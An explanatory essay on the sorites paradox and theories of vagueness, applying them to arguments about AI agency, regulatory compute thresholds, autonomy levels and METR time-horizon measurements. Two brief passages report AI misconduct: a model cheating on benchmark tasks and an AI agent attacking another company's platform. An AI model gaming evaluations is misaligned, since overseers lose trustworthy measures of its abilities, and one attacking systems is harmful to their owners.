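# Sorites Reasoning and Vagueness in Arguments about AI Agency Thresholds

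## Vague words, gradual change and two faulty inferences

A word is vague if it has borderline cases and no clear boundary. A borderline case is one to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. "Heap", "tall" and "old" are vague, and so are most of the words that people want to apply to artificial intelligence (AI), such as "agent", "intelligent" and "dangerous". AI systems often change in small steps, so some of them are likely to be borderline cases, and people draw strong conclusions from this.

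The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI as Normal Technology, that nobody will be able to observe the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks), because there is "no clear capability threshold that has particular significance". Critics of laws that single out AI models above a fixed amount of computing power have called the chosen figures arbitrary, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*.

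Both complaints have some merit, and Narayanan and Kapoor also have other arguments. But each complaint can easily lead to a faulty general inference. The no-threshold inference goes from "the change is gradual" or "there is no sharp line" to "there is no real or important difference between the ends". The arbitrary-line inference goes from "the word is vague" to "any line is arbitrary, so one place to draw it is as good as another, or no line is justified". A much older puzzle about heaps of grain helps show what is wrong with both inferences.

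### The heap argument

The Greek philosopher Eubulides usually gets the credit for the puzzle, which dates from the fourth century BC. Its name, the sorites paradox, comes from *soros*, the Greek for heap. Ancient Sceptics used it as a weapon against the Stoics' claims to knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) distinguishes several forms of it. The stepwise form consists of one plain fact and a long row of "if" statements:

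1. 10,000 grains of wheat make a heap.
2. If 10,000 grains make a heap, then 9,999 grains make a heap.
3. If 9,999 grains make a heap, then 9,998 grains make a heap.
4. And so on, down to: if 2 grains make a heap, then 1 grain makes a heap.
5. Therefore 1 grain makes a heap.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, modus ponens (from "P" and "if P then Q", infer "Q"), applied 9,999 times. The premises and the rule all look undeniable, yet the conclusion is absurd.

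The inductive form combines all the conditionals into one general claim: for every number n, if n + 1 grains make a heap, then n grains make a heap. This is the step premise, the claim that one tiny change never changes whether a word applies. Philosophers call this supposed feature of vague words "tolerance". The absurd conclusion then follows by a single use of mathematical induction.

The line-drawing form starts from two claims everybody grants, that 10,000 grains make a heap and that 1 grain does not. If grains are removed one at a time, there must then be a number n such that n + 1 grains make a heap and n grains do not. Yet hardly anyone can believe that a single grain makes the difference. It seems we must accept either this sharp line or the step premise, which says that removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. *Vagueness*, a chapter for the *Routledge Companion to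 Philosophy of Language*, describes the difficulty as being that "big changes are nothing but small changes chained together".

An argument must meet three conditions to count as a sorites. It needs a finite series of items ordered along a dimension that decides whether a word applies, such as number of grains for "heap" or height for "tall". Neighbouring items must differ only slightly or imperceptibly. The word must be true of the first item and false of the last. The third condition assumes that the two ends differ, so anyone who uses a sorites to show that they do not is contradicting one of its assumptions.

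AI cases may not meet the other conditions either. In *Vagueness*, an overview for cognitive scientists, Égré (2026) points out that a word like "intelligent" is vague in more than one way, because speakers have to settle which qualities matter, how to weigh them, and how much is enough. There may therefore be no single ordering of systems from clear non-cases to clear cases. Successive AI models can also differ by much more than the small steps a sorites argument needs, so whether a given change was gradual is an empirical question.

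The step premise is open to objection even without a theory of vagueness. The logician George Boolos noticed that it entails more than the one-step conditionals that make it attractive. If the step premise for "child" is true, then a person who is a child at the age of one day is still a child at 36,500 days, or about a hundred years, which nobody finds plausible. The heap argument also runs in the opposite direction. One grain does not make a heap, and adding a grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so 10,000 grains do not make a heap. Anyone who accepts the argument in both directions must hold that every collection of grains both is and is not a heap. In 1979 the philosopher Peter Unger avoided the contradiction by accepting only the arguments with negative conclusions, which meant that there are no heaps, no bald people and no rich people. Most theorists conclude instead that the argument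 contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is.

### How the main theories block the argument

Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, counts the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular theories of vagueness. Contextualism also belongs in this group. These theories disagree about whether a vague word has a threshold.

**The epistemic theory.** Epistemicists accept the line-drawing argument. They hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary, so one conditional in the stepwise argument is false, but nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known living defender, explains this ignorance by margins for error. If 5,000 grains made a heap and 4,999 did not, someone who judged that 5,000 grains make a heap would be right only by luck, and so would not know it. People can therefore know that a number of grains makes a heap only if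 the number is some way above the boundary. The boundary depends on how all speakers of the language are disposed to use the word, which is too complicated for anyone to trace.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* applies the view to childhood. If childhood has a last day, the chance that it is any particular day is tiny, and people round it down to zero. If the last day falls somewhere in a stretch of 2,000 equally likely days, the chance for each day is 0.0005. That is small enough to ignore, but the 2,000 chances add up to 1, so someone who bet against every day would lose one bet.

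Epistemicism holds that every vague word, including "agent", has a threshold where it stops applying. Nothing in the world need change abruptly at that point, since the last heap and the first non-heap still differ by one grain. Even so, epistemicists themselves concede that the view is intuitively hard to believe. Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, argues that it commits them to borders they cannot defend. Hartry Field objects that a rational man cannot be afraid that he has just passed the threshold into being old, which would be odd if there were such a threshold.

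Many supervaluationists think of vagueness as indecision. Speakers have never settled exactly what "heap" means, and there are many acceptable ways to make it precise, called "precisifications". A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Suppose there are just three acceptable precisifications, which put the smallest heap at 40, 50 and 60 grains. "A hundred grains make a heap" is true on all three, so it is true. "Ten grains make a heap" is false on all three, so it is false. "Forty-five grains make a heap" is true on one and false on two, so it is neither true nor false, and 45 grains are a borderline case. The step premise is false on all three, so it is false. But no single conditional is false on all three, so none is false. For example, "If 50 grains make a heap, so do 49" is false only when the smallest heap is 50 grains.

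"There is a number n such that n + 1 grains make a heap and n grains do not" is true on all three precisifications, so supervaluationists count it as true. But the number is 39 on one, 49 on another and 59 on the third, so it is not true of any particular number that the line falls there. Supervaluationists deny that this amounts to a sharp boundary. Critics reply that an existence claim with no true instance is hardly better than a sharp boundary. Williamson adds that familiar rules of inference, such as reductio ad absurdum, fail once the language contains the word "definitely". Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, accepts such oddities because she thinks it does better overall than its rivals. Whatever its merits as logic, the theory gives a practical test for disputes about where to draw a line, which is to check whether a claim holds on every acceptable precisification. If it does,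 the choice between them cannot affect it.

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose 101 collections of grain are numbered from 0, a clear heap, to 100, a clear non-heap, and the claim "this collection is a heap" becomes 0.01 less true at each step. The claim is then true of collection 40 to degree 0.60.

The most common rules come from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, and *Fuzzy Logic in Narrow Sense with Hedges* (2016) gives them formally. If A is true to degree a and B to degree b, then "if A then B" is true to degree min(1, 1 − a + b). The conditional falls short of full truth only by as much as B is less true than A. "If collection 0 is a heap, then collection 1 is a heap" has degree 1 − 1 + 0.99 = 0.99. "If collection 60 is a heap, then collection 61 is a heap" has degree 1 − 0.40 + 0.39, also 0.99. So all hundred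 conditionals are true to degree 0.99, the opening premise to degree 1, and the conclusion, that collection 100 is a heap, to degree 0.

The guaranteed degree of truth falls as premises are combined. Two premises true to degrees a and b guarantee a conclusion true only to degree max(0, a + b − 1). Two premises at 0.99 therefore guarantee 0.98, ten guarantee 0.90, fifty guarantee 0.50 and a hundred guarantee nothing. Each use of modus ponens with a 0.99 premise lowers the guarantee by 0.01, which is too little to notice at any one step.

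This explains well why the step premise is so tempting, since every instance of it is very nearly true. Degree theorists disagree about what is wrong with the heap argument. If an argument is valid whenever fully true premises guarantee a fully true conclusion, the heap argument is valid, but some of its premises are not fully true. In 1976 Kenton Machina proposed a stricter standard, on which the conclusion of a valid argument is never less true than its least true premise. By that standard the heap argument is invalid, because its least true premise is true to degree 0.99 and its conclusion to degree 0.

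On the degree theory, clear heaps change gradually into clear non-heaps, with no single dividing line. According to *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017), the main objection is false precision, since nothing about the use of "heap" could make 0.57 the right degree and 0.58 the wrong one. Mark Sainsbury objected that the theory replaces one artificial line with infinitely many, and "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A degree theorist can answer that the exact numbers are a model, just as a many-sided polygon is a good model of a circle although a circle has no sides.

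The rules for compound statements are awkward too. If "Donald is bald" has degree 0.5 and a conjunction takes the lower degree of its two parts, then "Donald is bald and Donald is not bald" is half true. Łukasiewicz's rule for combining premises gives that contradiction degree 0, but it also gives degree 0 to "Donald is bald and Donald is bald".

**Contextualism.** Contextualists hold that the standards for a vague word shift with the conversation, including with what the speaker has just said. When an examiner leads a speaker down the series one collection at a time, at some point she stops saying "heap". In 1994 Diana Raffman suggested that her standards then also shift backwards, so that she is now inclined to withdraw "heap" from the last few collections she had called heaps. No two neighbours get different verdicts under the same standards, so the step premise seems true of each pair.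 But the conditionals are all true together only if the standards change along the way, and in that case the argument equivocates on "heap".

For most contextualists, then, any boundary a vague word has holds only relative to a context. Delia Graff Fara combined this with the epistemic theory, arguing that the boundary is always sharp but moves with the speaker's interests, so that it never falls between the cases the speaker is considering. One objection is that contextualism explains the psychology of people who work through a series but does not address the argument about numbers. Jason Stanley raised another, based on grammar. In "if that is a heap then that is too, and if that is, then that is", the word "heap" occurs only once, which seems to leave no room for its standards to shift.

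None of these theories is generally accepted. This matters less for arguments about AI than one might expect, because none of the theories' defenders accepts the step premise as fully true, even though they disagree about whether there is a threshold, where it is and whether anyone could find it.

### Borderline cases of "borderline"

The boundary between a vague word's clear cases and its borderline cases is unclear, which is called higher-order vagueness. Twilight lies between day and night, for example, but nobody can name the minute at which it begins. Sorting things into clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases therefore requires two sharp lines where there seemed to be none.

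It causes trouble for several of the theories. In the example above, the supervaluationist needed a definite set of acceptable precisifications, which raises the question of why the line could be drawn at 40 grains but not at 39. Collins thinks that this problem defeats supervaluationism and that fuzzy logic, the family to which the degree theory belongs, may do better. That is far from certain, since a degree theorist still has to say where full truth ends. Sainsbury concluded that vague words have no boundaries at all, and that falling under one is more like being drawn to a magnetic pole than fitting into a pigeonhole.

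A few philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. As evidence, sceptics point out that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people seldom repeat "million" within a phrase either, and that such phrases are confusing but meaningful.

If higher-order vagueness is real, there is no exact point where the borderline cases begin, so a regulator cannot avoid controversy by drawing a line there. She can draw it well inside the clear cases, which leaves out some systems she might have wanted to cover, or she can use her discretion.

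### Ambiguity, ignorance and arbitrariness

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean an offspring of any age or a young person, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by explaining which she meant. She cannot remove the vagueness in the same way. If she says that by "child" she means anyone under eighteen, she has introduced a new, more precise use for her own purposes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness observes. Égré prefers to class vagueness as a special kind of ambiguity in which the readings lie close together. "Tall" can be read as "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. On either account, ordinary ambiguity is easier to resolve than vagueness.

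Disputes about AI often mix ambiguity and vagueness. In July 2026, days after an AI agent running on OpenAI models attacked another company's platform, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, meant an unmistakable break in which machines overtake people. Altman means a gradual transformation during which daily life goes on. The analyst Brian Jackson denied that the singularity had come, saying that AI was not yet setting its own goals or able to sustain itself. If the three agreed on one sense of "singularity", much of this disagreement would vanish, but that sense would still have borderline cases.

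Ignorance is also different from vagueness. Whether a boy is obese may be unclear at a glance but clear once somebody has measured him, so he is a borderline case only relative to one way of finding out. An absolute borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle. (Epistemicists regard this as ignorance too, but of a kind that nobody can remove.) It is easy to mistake a relative borderline case for an absolute one. "Where does a snake's tail begin?" seems unanswerable, but the tail begins where the ribcage ends. Similarly, testers can try to find out whether an AI model can break into a particular computer network. A model is not a borderline case of "dangerous" just because nobody has tested it yet.

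A line is arbitrary if there is no sufficient reason to put it exactly where it is rather than slightly higher or lower. In a commentary on AI policy, the Institute for Law & AI concedes that there is "something inherently arbitrary" about a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66. The phrase "faster than 65 miles per hour" is not vague, however. "Heap" is vague and has no exact line that could be called arbitrary, although some philosophers writing on moral status argue that vague thresholds are arbitrary too.

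Raffman's later theory, from 2014, ties vagueness most closely to arbitrariness. She holds that a word is vague because there are several equally permissible places to stop applying it. In a series of ballerinas aged from 60 down to 20, a competent speaker may stop calling them old at 33, at 32 or at 31.5, and each of these choices is arbitrary. But even on this theory, a speaker who still said "old" at 20 would be making a mistake.

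### Where the two inferences fail

The no-threshold inference, in full, goes like this:

1. The change from the first item to the last is gradual, and no sharp line divides the items that have the property from those that lack it.
2. If no sharp line divides two items, there is no real or important difference between them.
3. Therefore there is no real or important difference between the first item and the last.

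Premise 2 is false. No single grain marks the boundary between 10,000 grains and one, and no single day marks the boundary between an infant and a centenarian, yet both differences are plain and the second is enormous. Premise 2 is appealing because of the step premise. If no single step matters, it can seem that all the steps together don't matter either, but the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that one grain is a heap. The degree theory shows the error numerically, because a hundred losses of 0.01 add up to the loss of everything.

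Premise 1 can also fail, because a smooth rise in one quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model, does not rule out an abrupt change in another. Water in a kettle, for example, warms gradually and then boils. Some philosophers also deny that "conscious" has any borderline cases. If they are right, the line between conscious and not conscious is sharp, however gradual the physical change.

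Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about AGI still stands without premise 2. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose arrival was obvious and whose effects were immediate. AGI may well have no such observable moment, but the change could still be large. Their stronger claim, that AGI will have no immediate effect on the world, needs a separate argument. They argue that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy, and they expect AI to do the same. They also reject the idea of a critical point beyond which people could no longer stay in control, because they think an AI system's power depends on what people let it do. These claims are about economies and institutions, and the vagueness of "AGI" and the smoothness of progress are not evidence for or against them.

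Some researchers object that AGI "is not a coherent threshold to predict". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) grants that the term may be imprecise, but treats questions about what AI will be able to do, and how soon, as still relevant to decisions. It recommends that forecasters state explicitly what they are predicting and track several capabilities instead of one threshold.

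The arbitrary-line inference has a different flaw:

1. The word is vague.
2. If a word is vague, any exact line for it is arbitrary: there is no sufficient reason to put it exactly here rather than slightly higher or lower.
3. If a line is arbitrary in that sense, then one place for it is as good as another, or no line is justified.
4. Therefore one place for the line is as good as another, or no line is justified.

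Premise 2 is often true, or nearly so, but the argument fails at premise 3. The first half of premise 3 is itself a sorites. A speed limit of 65 is about as good as one of 66, and 66 is about as good as 67, but a hundred such steps lead to the false conclusion that 65 is as good as 165. A line can be no better than its near neighbours and still be better than distant alternatives. The second half confuses the reason for having a line with the reason for its exact position. There are excellent reasons to have a speed limit, even without proof that 65 is better than 66. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, most characteristics vary continuously, and governments set thresholds for them anyway.

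Some places to draw a line are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on vagueness names three standards for judging a precise replacement for a vague word: simplicity, fruitfulness and fidelity to existing usage. Defining a child as someone under eighteen draws the line among disputed cases and is easy to apply. Defining a child as someone under four would exclude clear cases of children, so it would need a very strong reason.

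Many complaints about "arbitrary" lines in AI law are about something other than where the line falls. ABC News quoted the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz on the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, asking what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. He could ask the same question about a threshold of 10^25 or 10^27, because it is about whether regulating large models does more good than harm.

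Another complaint is about using computing power as a proxy, an exactly measurable quantity that stands in for a vague property such as dangerous capability. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the figures in American and European law, and points out that developers can now reach similar capability with much less computing power. This serious objection to the proxy would remain even if "dangerous" were perfectly precise. Maldonado still wants lawmakers to draw a line, but to define it by capability and keep it up to date.

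The critics are right that some discretion remains. Within the borderline zone, a legislature or a company may choose among several lines, none better justified than the others. A developer whose model falls just above the chosen line can truthfully say that the model hardly differs from one just below it. That is a fair reason to put the line where falling just above it does little harm, or to let developers near it show that their models should not be covered. It doesn't affect the clear cases. On every acceptable way of making "heap" precise, 10,000 grains make a heap and one grain does not, whether the line is at 40 grains or 60.

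## When a machine counts as an agent

Writers on AI agents do not share one definition of "agent". The computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent in their textbook as something that acts in an environment, and their examples include worms, thermostats, airplanes and countries. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in another standard textbook, expect a computer agent to perceive its environment, adapt to change and pursue goals without constant direction. Many philosophers follow Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in reserving the word for beings that act on intentions, and some hold that only a conscious being can do that. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that both the engineers' loose use and the philosophers' strict one make it harder to judge what AI systems do. In the broadest sense, agency is the capacity to pursue goals through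 action, but accounts differ on what else it requires and whether it comes in degrees.

### From a thermostat to a model that works alone

These six systems seem to run from least to most agent-like:

1. a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room gets too cold;
2. a bacterium, which swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances;
3. a chess program that learned the game by playing against itself;
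4. a chat model, a program that has learned to predict text and answers when somebody types a question;
5. the same model with tools, such as a web browser and the ability to run code;
6. the same model working alone for days on a task that somebody gave it.

The no-threshold inference can start from either end. If we assume that a thermostat is not an agent, and no step in the series seems big enough to turn a non-agent into an agent, then a model that works alone for days is not an agent either. If we instead assume that the model is an agent, the same reasoning in reverse makes the thermostat an agent. As with heaps, the two conclusions are incompatible, so the reasoning supports neither.

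Some people hold that a thermostat is an agent, or that current AI systems are not, without relying on the step premise of a sorites argument. Poole and Mackworth's thermostat is an agent by definition. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems are not agents because they optimise objectives their designers fixed in advance and cannot adapt to the world as a living thing does. Anyone who rejects these views therefore has to dispute the definition or the facts about AI.

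A real sorites argument also needs tiny steps along one dimension, and only the end of this series allows them. A developer could let the model run alone for one minute, then two, and so on up to the 7,200 minutes in five days, and nobody would claim that the 4,001st minute made it an agent. She could also add tools one command at a time. But no single quantity rises in small steps from a bacterium to a chess program. The series may not even be in the right order. Formosa and colleagues regard a bacterium as a basic agent because it steers itself towards survival, so on their view the second system is an agent but the first and third are not.

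### Accounts that set a threshold

A threshold account lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) defend one, although they think earlier accounts set the bar too high by modelling agency on human beings. They see a "categorical difference" between a system with some agent-like qualities and an agent, because people treat the two differently. The owner of a cat that likes pushing things off tables comes to expect this and stops leaving mugs there. People rely on machines but do not trust them as they trust one another.

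On this account, a system is an agent if some things can be up to it. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. Three factors shape what is up to an agent: its accessible history (what this individual has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its environment) and the environment itself. The agent's actions change these factors, which then shape what it does next. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones that evolution or a designer gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to crack food open with a stone may then try the stone on every object it finds.

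Single-celled organisms fail the test because their reactions depend on the kind of organism they are, not on what the individual has learned. A Mars rover fails because people decide whether and how it explores. The language models of 2024 also failed, even with tools, because people prescribed both what they learned and what they were for. The nearest things to artificial agents were the inhabitants of a simulated town. Language models controlled them, stored memories of what happened to them and revised their plans accordingly. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling the inhabitants agents inside the simulation, but doubt that the design would work as well in the open world.

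None of this requires a sharp boundary. A list of conditions settles which features matter, but each condition can have borderline cases. A model that spends days writing a program will set itself dozens of subtasks that its user never mentioned. It is unclear whether these are new goals or only parts of the old one, and it may stay unclear however much anyone learns about the model. The argument from how people treat agents does not establish a sharp boundary either, because trust comes in degrees. A parent may leave a child alone for ten minutes but not for a weekend. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give good reasons to think that the difference between a thermostat and a cat matters, but not that it arises at one exact point.

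### Accounts in degrees and dimensions

Symons and Abumusab want AI ethics to give up threshold accounts of agency, mainly for a practical reason. If a car crashes while driving itself, someone has to work out which decisions the software made and which the driver made, and simply ruling that the car is not an agent doesn't help. The car's agency also varies with its surroundings. It may drive well on a motorway and badly in a busy city centre, and it may have almost no social agency, for example when drivers and pedestrians must follow local custom in making way for an ambulance.

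Yet Symons and Abumusab need a lower limit too. They borrow three conditions for minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues: a system must be distinct from its surroundings, be a source of activity in them, and regulate that activity by some norm. A gliding bird meets these conditions, but a drifting cloud does not. They argue that chatbots meet them at the level of conversation. They therefore disagree with threshold accounts partly about how high to set the threshold, and partly about whether to keep asking questions once a system falls on one side of it.

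The philosopher Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the single bar with five dimensions.

The most basic condition for agency is goal-directedness. A system is at least minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when disturbed, so that crediting it with goals helps predict what it will do. Bacteria meet this condition, but pocket calculators don't. At a higher level, a system represents how good various outcomes would be and which actions lead to them, then picks the action with the best expected result. Psychologists test animals for this ability by making a reward worthless and seeing whether the animal stops working for it.

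A system is autonomous in Dung's sense if it can start behaving by itself. Animals and computer-controlled video game characters can do this, but ChatGPT waits for a prompt. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.

Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A plain chat model has none, because it only produces text and a person must act on it. A system that acts while a person supervises has low efficacy, and one that reaches its goals in the physical world without assistance or monitoring has high efficacy. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on the other dimensions of agency.

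Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. It requires some grasp that an outcome can be worth reaching because of what it makes possible later. Dung counts this grasp only if the system learned it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize total reward over time, tends to produce this grasp.

Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Humans and perhaps some intelligent animals can do this.

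Dung's tests give the six systems roughly the profiles below. The ratings for the thermostat and the last two models come from applying the tests to new cases.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | borderline | borderline | borderline | none | none |
| Bacterium | low | low | high | none | none |
| Self-taught chess program | high | low | low | moderate | none |
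| Chat model | low | none | none | low | unclear |
| Same model with tools | low | none | low | low | unclear |
| Same model, alone for days | low | borderline | moderate | moderate | unclear |

A thermostat is a borderline case of having goals because it keeps a room at a set temperature when somebody opens a window but can handle almost no other situation. This also puts its autonomy and efficacy in doubt, since Dung holds that a system without goals scores zero on every other dimension of agency. A model that works for days without help after a person starts it is a borderline case of autonomy.

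### Why "more of an agent" may have no answer

Any two people can be compared in height, and any two piles in number of grains, but on Dung's account some systems cannot be ranked by agency. On a literal reading, system A has higher agency than system B only if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The bacterium scores higher than the chat model on autonomy and efficacy, and the chat model scores higher on planning, so neither is more of an agent than the other, nor are they equal.

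Often, neither of two systems may come out ahead on all five dimensions. If scores on the dimensions were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one system led on all five would be 2 × (1/2)^5, or one in sixteen. In practice the dimensions are related (planning, for instance, tends to go with general intelligence), so one system will lead on all five more often than that, but there is no reason to expect this for every pair.

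A weighted total would rank all systems in a single order, but someone would have to choose the weights. If "low" counts as 1, "moderate" as 2 and "high" as 3, and intentionality is left aside, equal weights give the bacterium 5 and the chat model 2. If planning counts five times as much as anything else, the chat model scores 6 and the bacterium 5. The meaning of "agent" doesn't seem to settle which weights are right.

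Supervaluationists count a claim as true when it holds on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. If every set of positive weights is acceptable, "A is more of an agent than B" is true in exactly the cases where Dung's rule makes it true. When each system is ahead on some dimension, the claim is true on some weightings and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. Anyone who can justify ruling out some weights, perhaps because they make one dimension count for almost everything, can compare more pairs.

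Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take a similar view, based on seven capacities that include representing the environment, learning from surprises and acting without outside control. They treat each agent as a point in a space with many dimensions, and doubt that the higher forms of agency can be ranked on one scale. A motion-sensitive light switch has next to no agency. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, has a modest amount, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. They add that agents may form clusters in this space, in which case there could be distinct types of agent with few systems in between, even though every dimension is continuous. Whether there are such gaps depends on which systems exist, so it cannot be inferred from the vagueness of "agent".

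Some researchers reject the idea of measuring how much agency a system has. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another in particular settings, so talk of AI's "increasing agency" makes no sense. They also think companies have a motive to talk this way, because it lets them shift blame for failures onto their software. Their view is plausible for responsibility, which depends heavily on social practice, but it is a weaker objection to the dimensions used to measure agency. Whether a program can start work without a prompt, or delete a file without a person's help, does not depend on what status anyone gives it.

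The lack of an ordering also weakens the inference that there is no threshold, because "AI is gradually becoming more of an agent" may not describe a single change. A company could greatly improve a model's planning in a year without changing its autonomy.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers often handle a continuum by dividing it into numbered levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation. The EU's AI Act also refers to "varying levels of autonomy", and company safety policies include tests of autonomous capability.

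For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. Their example is a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI:

- Operator (level 1): the user plans the research and does the searching, while the agent offers suggestions and summaries.
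- Collaborator (level 2): the two draft a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent plans and does the work and asks for the user's preferences. She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- Approver (level 4): the agent turns to the user only when it needs permission in specified risky situations.
- Observer (level 5): the user can only watch.

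Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, and the model, its tools and the computer it runs on are the same at all five. They therefore treat autonomy as a design decision that can vary independently of agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. One with many tools that keeps stopping to consult its user has more agency and less autonomy.

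This scheme separates its levels by the kind of control the user has. A regulator can often check this, for instance by finding out whether the user can take over, and the answer matters more to her than a position on a scale of "agent-likeness" would. The lines are not arbitrary in the way a speed limit of 65 is, but some vagueness remains. A level 1 agent is supposed to leave long-term planning to the user, yet Feng and colleagues list the boundary between long-term and short-term planning among their open questions. The line between levels 4 and 5 is sharper but not always important. An agent that must ask permission for a single trivial action is at level 4, although it is practically the same as a level 5 agent, which never asks. A developer could reach that point from a list of a thousand such actions by removing one at a time.

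Other schemes divide autonomy at different points. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has levels from 0 to 5, and from level 3 the agent can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several schemes, including one by Morris and colleagues that names its top level "agent", although most products sold as AI agents would not reach it. In that scheme "consultant" describes the AI at level 2, while for Feng and colleagues it describes the user at level 3. So saying that a product has "level 3 autonomy" means little without naming the scale.

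The argument in Mitchell and colleagues' *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) depends only on the top of a scale. The levels on their scale, as Timaite and Castelle describe them, also depend on how much control people keep. Unclear boundaries lower down are no objection to the argument, whether or not it is sound, because a proposal to avoid one end of a scale can leave a wide margin below it.

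### Time horizons as a continuous scale

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known continuous measure of what AI agents can do, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The tasks are mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. The AI agent then attempts each task six times.

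METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If a task takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b log t)), where METR chooses a and b to fit the agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the t at which this chance is one half. The chance falls gradually around that point, with no jump. If a model with a two-hour horizon has a 62% chance on one-hour tasks, the curve gives it 38% on four-hour tasks and 27% on eight-hour ones. METR also reports the horizon for 80% success, which is always shorter.

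Time horizon estimates rose quickly in 2026 and became less certain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test set has few long tasks. In January METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which changed the estimates for models it had already measured. By May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

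OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised another difficulty in June because it cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a result of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if the cheating runs are left out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR did not regard any of these results as robust. Choosing between the rules means deciding what counts as "success", and that decision changes the figure far more than any borderline case of "hour" could.

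In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update as evidence that progress is also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is growth of about 0.6% a day, which is too little to notice, but tenfold in a year. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

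The time-horizon scale is smooth, but equal multiples on it are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

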